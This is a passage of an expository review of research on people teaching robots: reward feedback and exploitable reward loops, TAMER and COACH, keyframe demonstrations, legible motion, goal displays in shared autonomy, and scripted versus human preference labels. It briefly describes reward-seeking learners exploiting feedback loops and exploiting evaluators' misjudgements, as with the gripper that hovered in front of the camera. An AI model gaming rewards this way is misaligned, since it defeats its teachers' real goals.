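Suppose a dog has to walk from tile A to tile B and then into a house, where the lesson ends. Its owner gives it a reward of +0.5 for stepping from A to B, +1 for entering the house and −0.2 for stepping back from B to A. If the dog interprets these rewards as "right" and "wrong", it will go straight into the house, but if it wants the highest total, it can walk back and forth between the tiles forever, earning 0.3 on each round trip.

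Discounting future rewards does not necessarily prevent this. If a reward loses 10% of its value for each step of delay, entering the house from B is worth 1, while pacing back and forth is worth

(−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9²) = 1.32

so the dog keeps pacing. With a 20% discount, pacing is worth only 0.56 and the dog goes in. The owner could also break the loop by giving −0.5 for stepping back, or by rewarding only the final step.

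*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people create such loops. The researchers showed 39 people a nine-tile grid in which a path ran up one side and along the top to a house, and a garden filled the other four tiles. Each of 24 virtual dogs took one step, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

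Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback containing at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog could exploit. The researchers counted a longer loop through the garden only if the participant had said that a dog would prefer that mixture of scolding and praise to neither. One loop took the dog up the path, down through the garden and back to the start, and earned an average of +1.20 per lap.

Participants mostly followed one of two strategies. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, so it could earn rewards by pacing back and forth in a loop. Eleven of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so most had understood the goal. Making the rewards and punishments physical made little difference. In a follow-up with 80 people, 36 of 40 gave feedback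 that allowed such loops when the scale ran from shocks to biscuits, as did 35 of 40 when it ran from harsh scolding to strong praise.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards mainly to communicate which actions are correct, and expect the learner to understand this. But someone who meant to reinforce good behaviour and didn't think several steps ahead would create the same loops. When asked what a dog would prefer, participants could recognise a sequence that earned more reward, but this doesn't show that they noticed it while teaching. The researchers also had people train programs that responded to feedback, some by seeking reward and some by treating rewards as signals, and report the same bias towards communication. Whatever the reason for the loops, a robot that maximises praise would be unsafe to train this way.

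### TAMER and COACH

Baraka and colleagues note that instead of adding up a person's feedback, some methods learn to predict it, while others use it to measure how much better or worse an action was than the robot's current policy.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), predicts the feedback. It assumes that a person has already considered an action's long-run consequences when they praise it. For each action in each state, the robot learns a prediction H of the feedback h it would receive:

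H ← H + α(h − H)

The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding the feedback it might get later. At tile B, it compares +1 for entering the house with −0.2 for stepping back, and goes in. TAMER would work less well with the 16 people who rewarded any step on the path. If they praised walking away from the house as much as walking towards it, the two predictions would be equal and the robot would have no reason to prefer either direction.

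COACH assumes that people judge an action against what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues treat feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is its long-run value minus the average value of what the policy would do in that state. Suppose a dog can step forward, which is worth 1, or step back, which is worth 0. If it steps forward half the time, the average is 0.5 and stepping forward has an advantage of +0.5. Once it steps forward 95% of the time, the advantage is only +0.05. The teacher's praise should therefore fade as the dog improves.

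COACH adjusts the parameters of the policy by

α × feedback × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action the robot took, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, scolding makes it less likely, and silence leaves it alone. If praise fades because the robot has mastered the task, COACH keeps the behaviour. A program that predicts feedback could wrongly conclude that the action has become less good.

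Ho and colleagues' other experiments suggest that real teachers fall between the two assumptions. People trained a single virtual dog that improved over several "days" regardless of their feedback. Their rewards for correct steps along the path shrank, but still averaged about 0.65 after the dog had performed perfectly for two days and, in a second group, about 0.43 after seven. If people had rewarded only improvement over the dog's usual behaviour, these rewards should have been close to zero.

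Fading rewards also weakened the loops. Among the 37 people in the first group, the lap through the garden still earned an average of +0.67 at the end. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reports that 24 of them gave the lap a positive total. Among the 41 people in the second group, the lap's average was not significantly different from zero, although shorter loops along the path may have remained.

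Sophie's players seemed to do the opposite. They sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and sent them increasingly often over the first three quarters of training. However, this result concerns how frequent rewards were, while the earlier one concerns how large they were. Sophie was also still learning, and some players said that they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. They also used object rewards less over time, after noticing that these had no special effect. A teacher's standard and method can therefore change during a lesson, partly in response to the learner.

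### Showing poses and answering questions

In kinesthetic teaching, a person takes hold of a robot's arm and moves it to demonstrate a task. This can show the robot how far to tilt a cup, while praise can indicate only that it tilted the cup too far. The robot usually records the whole trajectory, including pauses and shaky movements. Alternatively, the person can move the arm to a few important poses, called keyframes, and the robot works out how to move between them. To teach pouring, they might record the cup upright above a bowl, then tilted, then upright again.

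With keyframes, the person doesn't have to move a heavy arm smoothly, but the demonstration leaves out the speed and shape of the motion between poses. Stirring would need many keyframes, and if the person forgets to record a pose above an obstacle, the robot may try to go straight through it. Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012), in *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, compared keyframes with full trajectories in a study of 34 people. They concluded that the methods complement each other and proposed a hybrid that allows both in one demonstration.

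A robot can also ask about what a demonstration leaves unclear. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, studied three types of question. A robot learning to pour could make an attempt and ask whether it was right, ask the person to demonstrate pouring from a new starting position, or ask whether the cup has to stay above the bowl. Participants considered the last type, questions about features, the smartest.

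How much effort an answer takes depends on what the robot asks for. A yes or no is easy to give unless the robot's attempt was only half right. A new demonstration gives the robot more information, but the person has to move the arm again. A short answer about a feature can replace several demonstrations if the person understands the feature and knows what they want.

### Competence, clear motion and corrections

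A robot's mistakes and movements could affect when people correct it. Wang and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in which 60 people supervised a robot arm sorting shapes. The arm was either competent or incompetent, and it moved in one of three ways. Predictable motions took a short, efficient route, legible motions exaggerated the direction to make the destination clear early, and illegible motions headed for the wrong places first. Ten people supervised each combination of competence and motion.

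The table gives the published averages. The last three rows combine all types of motion.

| Measure | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time before first correction, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Time before first correction, predictable motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Planned path remaining at correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Planned path remaining at correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
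| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |

By these figures, people corrected the competent robot earlier and more readily, although Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually succeeds and are more lenient with one that often fails.

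However, the last row does not fit the rows above it. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 75 of every 100 trials. If people missed 11.3% of these, they left about 8.5 failures uncorrected, along with 24.5 of the 25 successes. Failures should therefore make up about 26% of the uncorrected trials, not the 4.1% listed in the last row. The same calculation for the competent robot gives 1%, not the listed 7.1%.

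The figures agree much more closely if the labels "competent" and "incompetent" were swapped. The expected values are then 3.7% and 8.6%, compared with the published 4.1% and 7.1%. A swap would also mean that the finding about missed and unnecessary corrections is reversed and matches the researchers' original prediction. A mistake in calculating the last row could also explain the discrepancy. Until someone checks the data, it would be unwise to design a robot on the assumption that people are more forgiving of incompetent ones.

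Making the robot's motion more legible did not significantly change how accurately people judged whether it needed help. When the robot was incompetent, however, the effort people put into a correction was less closely tied to its precision with legible motion than with predictable motion. A robot that treats harder pushes as more precise could therefore be overconfident in some situations.

The 876 corrections that Wang and Fitzgerald later analysed are those that people made in the first 90% of the arm's planned motion. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* attributes a full set of 3,585 corrections by 120 people to the 2025 study, but the paper on that study reports just over 1,950 corrections by 60 people. The later papers do not explain the difference. The 876 are about a quarter of the 3,585, so most people seem to have waited until the arm had nearly finished, and a robot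 that relies on early corrections may receive very few.

### When teacher and robot adapt to each other

A person adapts to what the robot appears to have learned, which may differ from what it has actually learned. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) proposes a scale for how closely a robot's learning follows the teaching. The scale runs from robots that do not learn from the interaction, to those that learn once after the whole session, to those that learn after each episode, to those that learn at every moment. Some robots combine several of these, for example by adjusting their grip continuously but updating their plans overnight.

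Dallas and colleagues applied the scale to 20 studies. In several, the robots were not learning, but their scripted gaze and responses still led people to exaggerate their movements or change the timing of their demonstrations. These changes could not affect what the robot did next.

A robot that learns only after the session can still influence its teacher. Hou and colleagues (2023) tested such a robot, which either moved to a new position between demonstrations or stayed where it was. People who taught the moving robot attached more importance to giving varied demonstrations. In another study by the same group, people gave redundant demonstrations and reported a higher workload when the robot collected all the demonstrations before it started learning. Teaching was faster and less demanding when the robot asked for particular demonstrations as it learned.

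Dallas and colleagues conclude, on limited evidence, that the timing of human input matters more than the amount. They chose their 20 studies from the reference list of one overview, by Baraka and colleagues, and did not attempt a systematic review. Some of the results they cite also involve changes other than timing. For example, Bıyık and colleagues found that adding comparisons to demonstrations improved learning, but the comparisons were a different type of input and also came later. Three of the studies combined continuous learning with feedback at particular moments, but none tested continuous learning by itself.

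Teaching methods are also harder to evaluate when the person and the robot both adapt. If a robot changes its behaviour after each correction, two people who start with slightly different corrections will soon be supervising robots that behave differently. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using an arm that only appeared to learn, and Ho and colleagues by using a dog that improved on a fixed schedule. These designs isolate how people react to a given behaviour, but they can't show how people would react to a robot that really learned from their teaching.

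### Who the teachers were

Wang and colleagues recruited participants from a university community, with an average age of 27.5. Sophie's players rated their machine learning experience at 3.7 out of 7 on average, which Thomaz and colleagues considered above average. Ho and colleagues recruited a more varied group of online workers, but had them teach cartoon dogs. Their expectations of a dog may not carry over to a robot arm, which few people have experience training.

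Studies with small groups can also miss real effects. Wang and colleagues had 20 people for each type of motion. Groups of this size give a study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for an effect on human behaviour, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The study did not find that legible motion improves people's judgement, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

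Counting every correction as a separate data point can create the opposite problem, making results look more certain than they are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened in their analysis of timing. Each person contributed about 32 corrections. If corrections by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, for example, the 1,950 corrections would provide only about as much information as 270 independent ones.

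Most teaching sessions were also short. Wang and colleagues' participants supervised the arm for about an hour, and missed more of the necessary corrections in the first half than in the second (p = 0.0095). If people are still learning to supervise after half an hour, a single session is a poor guide to how they would treat a robot they had owned for a year. The home studies of people with quadriplegia lasted five and twelve days, but each followed only one person.

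In the experiments with Sophie, the virtual dogs and the sorting arm, the researchers decided what the learner should do, and in several they paid or promised to pay people more if the learner succeeded. Assigning the goal gave the researchers a right answer to measure against, as in Bajcsy and colleagues' cup-carrying study, but it left out teachers who are still working out what they want. Someone teaching a robot to arrange their own kitchen may praise an arrangement on Monday and reject it on Tuesday. They may have made a mistake or changed their mind, and a study with an assigned goal cannot show how a robot should tell the difference.

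## Robots that show what they have learned

A person teaching a robot usually has to guess from its movements what it has learned. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone using a joystick to steer a robot arm that should put a coffee cup upright on the lower of two shelves. When the arm heads for the shelves, the person may let go before the robot has worked out which shelf they want, or keep steering needlessly after it has. If the cup ends up on the right shelf, they may trust the robot with a full cup the next day, even though it has not learned to keep the cup upright.

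### Predictable and legible motion

The simplest way for a robot to reveal its goal is by how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties that can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

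Suppose a cup and a bowl stand side by side across a table from a robot, with the cup on the right. A straight reach for the cup is predictable, but for much of the way the arm could just as well be heading for the bowl. If the arm swings out to the right first, an observer can rule out the bowl sooner, but the detour would seem odd to someone who already knew the robot was reaching for the cup.

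Both definitions assume that people expect efficient motion. If a path has cost C, its predictability is exp(−C), so the cheapest path is the most predictable. To infer the goal, the observer considers how much of a detour the path so far would be for each object:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

CASA, the shared-autonomy method that detects unlisted goals, calculates extra cost in the same way. A path's legibility is the average probability of the true goal along the way, and early moments count more. Suppose the two objects are equally likely at first. Halfway along the straight path, the extra cost might be 0 for the cup and 0.5 for the bowl, which gives the cup a probability of 62%. On the curved path, extra costs of 0.3 for the cup and 2.1 for the bowl would give the cup a probability of 86%. The curved path would be 74% as predictable as the straight one.

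Exaggeration stops helping at some point, although the legibility formula does not always reflect this. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with two objects and a simple cost, a wider swing always improves the score. They therefore capped the cost of the path and tested seven versions, from a straight line to a very wide curve. People watched a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two targets and stopped it when they felt sure which target it was heading for. In the 297 usable responses, moderate curves were significantly more legible than the straight line, but raising the cap from 40 to 320 brought no further improvement.

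In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the motion. Their confidence, counted as negative when they guessed wrong, was highest for the moderate curve. People who saw the widest curve were more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither target (p < 0.001).

Some scenes leave little room for exaggeration. If the robot wants the middle one of three objects, a swing to either side suggests the wrong one, so the straight path is the most legible. Near an obstacle, the most legible path may pass closer to the obstacle than people expect. Still, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion seemed to improve both performance in a physical collaboration task and ratings of qualities such as trust or comfort.

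### Teaching people the reward by example

Legible motion shows where a robot is going now, but not what it would do in a different situation. A passenger whose car brakes suddenly to merge behind another car may be frightened unless they know that the car gives safety far more weight than speed. People can learn this by riding in the car, but *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2019) notes that it may take a long time. On an empty road, for example, a cautious car and an aggressive one both keep to their lane at the speed limit.

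*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of this work, describes how a car could choose more informative examples of its behaviour. The method reverses the roles in inverse reinforcement learning, so that the person infers θ from the robot's behaviour. The program uses the car's true weights and a model of how people learn to pick, from 21,216 simulated traffic situations, the one in which the car's behaviour would most increase the person's belief in those weights. It then repeats the process, choosing up to ten examples in total.

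The robot's choice of examples depends on its model of the person. An exact learner would rule out every θ for which the car's path was not optimal. One example was enough for such a learner, because every wrong θ would have produced a slightly different path in that situation. Real people cannot see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried models in which a person accepts any θ whose best path is close enough to the one they saw. Closeness could mean a similar reward, a similar position on the road or the same general strategy, such as merging in front. Huang and colleagues also compared models in which the person rules out a θ completely with models in which the person only considers it less likely.

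The researchers analyzed results from 161 participants after excluding people who failed an attention check. Each participant watched one set of examples and then, in each of six new situations, tried to pick the car's path from four options. The most successful model compared positions and ruled out any θ whose path was too far from the example. People taught with it did better than those taught with the exact model (p = 0.025), but this comparison is biased toward the position-based model because the researchers had selected it as the best of five using the same data. Most of the other models did little better than the exact model.

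The models based on reward did worst on average, and one of them is equivalent to the noisily rational model. The noisily rational model may therefore describe poorly how people learn from robots, even where it is useful for describing how people teach robots.

The best model's examples did not significantly outperform eight situations chosen at random (p = 0.23). One reason was that one-sided examples misled people. Those who saw the car merge in front of other cars but never behind them tended to assume it always merged in front. They did worse on merging behind than people who had seen no merging at all. When the researchers added examples to cover every strategy, the method beat random examples (p = 0.049, without correcting for the number of comparisons). Covering every strategy with randomly chosen examples was not enough. The number of examples a group saw barely correlated with how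 well it did.

### Testing what the person has understood

A robot that shows a fixed set of examples cannot adapt when someone misunderstands one of them. The method in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chose demonstrations by considering what else a person might have expected the robot to do. It improved people's grasp of the ideas it taught last but worsened their grasp of those it taught first, perhaps because it moved on too quickly. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) therefore added tests.

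Their example is a delivery robot for which crossing a patch of mud is as bad as taking three extra steps. It first takes two extra steps to avoid the mud, which shows that crossing a patch is at least as bad as two steps. A person who sees this might think the robot would avoid mud however long the detour, so the most useful next example shows it driving straight through. If the detour would have taken four extra steps, the person can conclude that crossing a patch is no worse than four steps. Each example should add one new piece of information that is just within the person's reach, an idea educators call the zone of proximal development.

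To find such examples, the program uses a particle filter to track what the person may believe about the weights. After each short lesson, it asks the person to predict the robot's route. If the answer is wrong, the program updates its estimate of their beliefs, shows them the right route and a simpler demonstration, and tests them again. If they fail again, it keeps testing and correcting them until they succeed.

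Lee and colleagues compared three groups of 68 people online. One group saw only demonstrations, another also took tests and saw the right answers, and the third received the full method. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for all three. Participants then predicted the robot's behaviour in new places. The regret of their predicted routes averaged 0.42 with demonstrations alone and 0.24 with the full method, a reduction of 43% (p = 0.027). The group that took tests without the extra teaching averaged 0.29, which was not significantly different from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the harder of two tasks, in which the robot had to decide whether fetching a skateboard was worth the trip.

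However, people who received the full method did not rate their understanding any higher (p = 0.41), so a designer who relied on ratings would have missed the improvement in accuracy. In the harder task, people who were given tests but no extra teaching found the system less usable than those who were given only demonstrations, and several asked for more demonstrations.

### Explaining a reward in words or numbers

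A robot could instead state its weights. Saying that mud carries the same penalty as three steps takes one sentence and is more precise than the two demonstrations, which only place the penalty between two and four steps. But raw weights can mislead when features have different scales, because the sizes of the weights are then not comparable. Huang and colleagues' car had a weight of −64 on closeness to another car and −0.5 on distance from its goal. A passenger might conclude from these weights that the car was extremely cautious, although the researchers had chosen them so that it would not be.

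It therefore makes more sense to explain a trade-off in units the person knows, such as steps or seconds. Even then, the person has to work out what the trade-off implies in a new situation. Huang and colleagues argue that people need only a qualitative sense of a robot's trade-offs, not the ability to write down the reward. The robot could combine a statement with an example, so that the person learns both the rule and what it looks like in practice. For a reward network with no short list of weights, any such statement would be a simplification.

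In both teaching experiments, the researchers also fixed the rewards in advance. A robot that is still learning could use the same methods to show its current estimate, but the experiments did not test whether this would help people correct it.

### Displaying the robot's guesses

In shared autonomy, the robot's guess about the person's goal can change from moment to moment, so the person needs to see it during the task. Mullen and colleagues used an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on the real scene. It showed the robot's possible paths, with likely ones in bright orange and unlikely ones fading away. But a headset display is no use to someone who is looking elsewhere, so the researchers also built a wristband that squeezes and vibrates when the robot needs help. It does so when the expected loss from the robot's planned action passes a threshold:

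expected loss = Σ P(g) × (value of the best action for g − value of the planned action)

Far from the shelves, moving straight ahead is nearly ideal for either shelf, so the loss is small. Near them, the robot has to go up or down. If the shelves are equally likely and moving straight ahead has a loss of 4 for either one, the expected loss is 4, and the wristband vibrates at the top and bottom to prompt a movement up or down. The program chooses the direction of the prompt based on how informative the answer is likely to be.

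Ten people played a game on a screen that faced away from the robot while trying four kinds of feedback: a display on the game's screen, a headset, a wristband, and the headset and wristband together. The headset alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the wristband alone or the display. The wristband improved people's game scores, so it freed some of their attention. People spent the least time steering with both devices (p < 0.01), and they preferred the combination.

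The combination also had the highest "teaching efficiency", which is the robot's final belief in the correct goal divided by the time the person spent steering. A robot that reached 90% after ten seconds would score 0.09, while one that reached 80% after five would score 0.16. The result therefore shows that the robot learned more per second of steering, not that it ended up more accurate. Several participants found the headset uncomfortable, which may have worsened its results.

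In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a display should reveal. Twenty-five people steered a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. The robot inferred and assisted in the same way throughout, and only the feedback changed. A screen could outline the robot's top guess or show every candidate with a percentage. A voice could name the top guess whenever it changed or read out all the likely ones with their percentages.

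All four displays made the robot's guess match the assigned goal more of the time and change less often. Since the robot inferred the goal from the joystick, the displays must have worked by changing how people steered. The four displays did not differ significantly, so showing the alternatives and percentages did not measurably improve on showing the top guess.

Trust followed a different pattern. Only the simple visual display raised it significantly, and only for recycling, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. The table shows which option people preferred for each task:

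| Feedback | Shelves | Recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, top guess | 24% | 48% |
| Screen, all guesses | 52% | 16% |
| Voice, top guess | 12% | 16% |
| Voice, likely guesses | 0% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Steering without assistance | 4% | 8% |

Many people liked seeing the percentages in simple scenes but not in cluttered ones. They could ignore numbers on a screen more easily than a voice, which one participant called "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Some preferred brief spoken messages because they could keep their eyes on the objects.

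### Assistance that reveals the goal

A robot can avoid dividing the person's attention by making its assistance legible. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, have the robot choose the action with the highest value of

λ × legibility + progress towards the inferred goal

Legibility here is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that a person would make that movement if they wanted the inferred goal divided by the probability that they would make it if they wanted the alternative most easily confused with it. When λ is zero, the robot takes the direct route.

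In a simulation with 20 people and two targets close together, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. People were right 54% of the time with direct assistance, barely better than guessing. They were right 96% of the time with λ = 5 and 99% with λ = 10. But the stronger setting did not improve their ratings of the collaboration, and some found it too assertive.

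Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. Legible assistance raised the average rating for intuitiveness from 5.08 to 8.25 out of 10 and reduced the average strength of their joystick input by 27%. But the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), so total input fell by only about 18%. For safety reasons, the researchers did not pause the real arm to ask people about its goal, so the evidence that people understood it better comes from the simulation.

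The robot can also communicate through how readily it responds. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, adapt impedance control so that the arm feels sluggish when the person steers away from the inferred goal. While the robot is unsure, its resistance to motion is proportional to

d₁ − d₂ cos(angle between the person's direction and the robot's)

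With d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, this gives 1 when the directions agree, 2 when they are at right angles and 3 when they are opposite. Once the robot is confident, it instead follows a command more strongly the closer that command is to the robot's preferred direction.

Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, used this method to grasp objects with a game controller and with a force-feedback device. Sometimes they kept one goal, and sometimes a sound told them to switch goals once or twice. The method significantly reduced completion time and the disagreement between the person's commands and the robot's, compared with both ordinary shared autonomy and no assistance. Ordinary shared autonomy did not significantly reduce disagreement, and it did worse than no assistance when people switched back and forth. Ten of the twelve preferred the new method.

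Chen and colleagues interpret the lower disagreement as better mutual understanding. But people may have followed the robot's guidance because it was easier, whether or not they understood the reason for it. The guidance forces also helped move the arm and kept it out of positions where it would become hard to control, so some of the time saved may not have come from communication.

### Clear signals and misplaced confidence

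Making a robot's guess clearer is most useful when the person can see that the guess is wrong and can still overrule it. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when a robot is confident in the wrong goal, and they warn that legible assistance might make the mistake more obvious but also harder to resist. Their robot takes a larger share of control as its confidence grows, and takes full control when the person lets go of the joystick. Chen and colleagues' switching tasks provide some indirect evidence, because the robot could have committed to the old goal before the sound. Guidance still helped on average, but people had been told to switch, so they knew they had to steer somewhere else.

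Percentages can mislead people even when the display is accurate. In the earlier example, a robot became 98% sure that a person reaching for a spoon wanted the cup. Highlighting the cup would alert the person to the mistake, but adding "98%" could suggest strong evidence when the robot had only compared the cup with the bowl. Higher trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it, and Belsare and colleagues measured how much people trusted the robot but not whether they trusted it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

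A display also shows only what the robot's designers chose to represent. Mullen and colleagues' list of goals for the coffee cup included both its position on the shelves and whether it stood upright, so the headset could show a plan to lay the cup on its side. If the list had contained only positions, the headset could have highlighted the correct shelf without warning that the robot might tip the cup on the way.

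## Simulated teachers and real ones

In many of the studies described so far, the researchers chose the goal so that they could check what the robot had learned. A scripted teacher is a program that replaces the person as well. When the robot asks which of two clips is better, the program adds up the true reward in each and picks the clip with the higher total.

Using a scripted teacher saves a great deal of time. Results in reinforcement learning vary from run to run, so researchers repeat each experiment. Ten runs with 10,000 labels each, at four seconds per label, would take a person 111 hours for just one algorithm on one task. A script also answers the same question the same way every time, and its reward function provides a score for the finished policy. Tests with people lack such a score because researchers have no direct access to a person's reward function, as *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith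 and colleagues, 2021) explains.

Using a script in place of a human teacher builds in assumptions about how the teacher judges. The script compares clips by adding up the rewards that the benchmark's designers specified. It also reads positions and speeds from the simulator, so it can distinguish clips that look identical to a person. A script would not have made the mistake that OpenAI's evaluators made when the gripper hovered in front of the camera. Tests with a perfect teacher therefore cannot reveal whether a program learns to exploit errors in human judgement, a risk that Kaufmann and colleagues mention.

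### Teachers with built-in faults

B-Pref is a benchmark that makes scripted teachers less perfect. It has six of them:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the noisily rational model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Counts each moment 10% less than the one after it |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips are too poor |
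| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |

In a clip of 50 steps, the myopic teacher puts 65% of the weight on the last ten. The thresholds for skipping and for ties rise as the robot improves. If a robot averages 400 points in 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip is worth 20 points on average. The threshold is a tenth of that, so the teacher calls a tie when two clips differ by less than 2 points.

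Lee and colleagues used these teachers to compare PEBBLE with a version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two simulated walking robots and two tasks for a robot arm. Even with faulty teachers, PEBBLE did better in most of the environments, and by a wide margin on the arm tasks. But both methods often performed poorly with the two teachers that could give wrong answers. Lee and colleagues also tried Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers with the mistake teacher on a walking task, and it barely helped.

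Some departures from the oracle helped. On the four-legged robot, allowing ties and skipped questions worked better than requiring a choice every time, presumably because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips turns a trivial difference into a firm preference.

In the benchmark, asking about clips that the reward networks could not confidently rank also worked well. On the four-legged robot it worked better than asking at random, even though the "equal" teacher answered more of these questions with a tie. Hejna and Sadigh had the opposite experience with real people, who often could not tell such clips apart. A method for choosing questions can therefore work well with a scripted teacher even if it picks questions that people cannot answer.

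Lee and colleagues switched on one fault at a time, and acknowledge that real behaviour may not match any single fault exactly. A more basic limit is that all six teachers work from the same reward function. Their labels may misjudge it or reflect only part of the clip, but they never reflect anything the designers left out. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) relaxes this somewhat by giving each scripted user a different set of weights, though the users still differ only in ways the researchers thought of. It then uses B-Pref's faults to alter 16% or 28% of the labels.

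### The same tasks with human labels

In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, scripted labels usually produced better policies than human labels did. But policies trained on human labels sometimes did better than policies trained on the true reward, possibly because people give credit for visible progress, while the true reward may arrive only at the end.

Giving credit for progress can also backfire. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human labels beat scripted ones in one game, Beamrider, did about as well in most others, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The paper attributes the worse results mainly to people's attempts to encourage intermediate steps, which taught the network the wrong reward.

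*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that scripts can mislead researchers. Its reward network uses what happened earlier in a clip and learns which moments matter most. The paper compares it with a network that scores each moment by itself and one that has a memory but weights all moments equally. The table gives average scores. For the maze and walking tasks, 100 is an expert's score, and for the arm tasks, the scores are success rates in per cent.

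| Tasks | Labels | Each moment alone | With memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

On the walking and hopping tasks, a researcher who used only the script would have chosen the network with a memory, while one who used human labels would have chosen the Preference Transformer. This reversal is weak evidence because it depends heavily on one hopping task whose results varied enormously between runs. The two simpler networks' lower scores with human labels are better evidence because they appear in all three groups of tasks.

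Kim and colleagues call the disagreement between human and scripted labels "quite high" on every task. In one pair of clips, the script favoured a four-legged robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped onto its back, while the human teacher chose the other clip. However, the human teachers were the researchers themselves, and their written instructions were to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer to the goal. The human and scripted labels were therefore partly based on different criteria.

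Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, used about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. On a left-turn driving task, the workers' labels agreed with those of experts 98% of the time after the researchers had shown the workers five expert examples and discarded labels from work that fell below an accuracy threshold. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the selection. The figure measures agreement between workers and experts, not between people and a script.

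In driving, policies trained on the crowd's labels succeeded in 71% of attempts on average, compared with 63% for scripted labels and 70% for a hand-written reward with eight factors. The crowd's labels also gave a higher average score in each of five Atari games, but in three of them the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. The difference was clearest in Breakout, at 33.5 points against 3.0. Human labels had done badly in that game in 2018, but the two results need not conflict, because the earlier programs also had demonstrations and kept training against the learned reward, while Yuan and colleagues' programs learned from fixed recordings.

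For simulated walking, the effect of replacing scripted labels with the crowd's depended on the rest of the system. With one learning algorithm, the change lowered the average score from 74.8 to 51.9 with a simple reward network but raised it from 63.3 to 71.8 with a transformer. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports a similar case, in which one of three methods did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones while the other two hardly changed.

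Two features of these experiments make the final scores hard to interpret. The benchmarks score policies with the same reward function the script uses to answer, so a policy may lose points for doing what people wanted. Algorithms that learn from fixed recordings also tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, so if the recordings are good, a policy can score well even with a bad reward. On one walking task with expert data, Yuan and colleagues' most reliable algorithm scored between 109 and 112 whether the reward came from people, a script or the benchmark.

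Disagreement between human labels and a benchmark's reward can raise doubts about the benchmark. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human labels for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the benchmark's reward in 60% of comparisons in one set of recordings and 55% in another. The paper calls this noise, but random answers would contradict the reward only half the time. The labelers may have been judging something other than what the reward measures, or the data may be faulty.

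*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a kind of comparison in which most labellers preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. It gives no count, and the five volunteer labellers could see each clip's total reward, which would tend to bring their answers closer to those of a scripted teacher.

### Judging the decisions, not the reward

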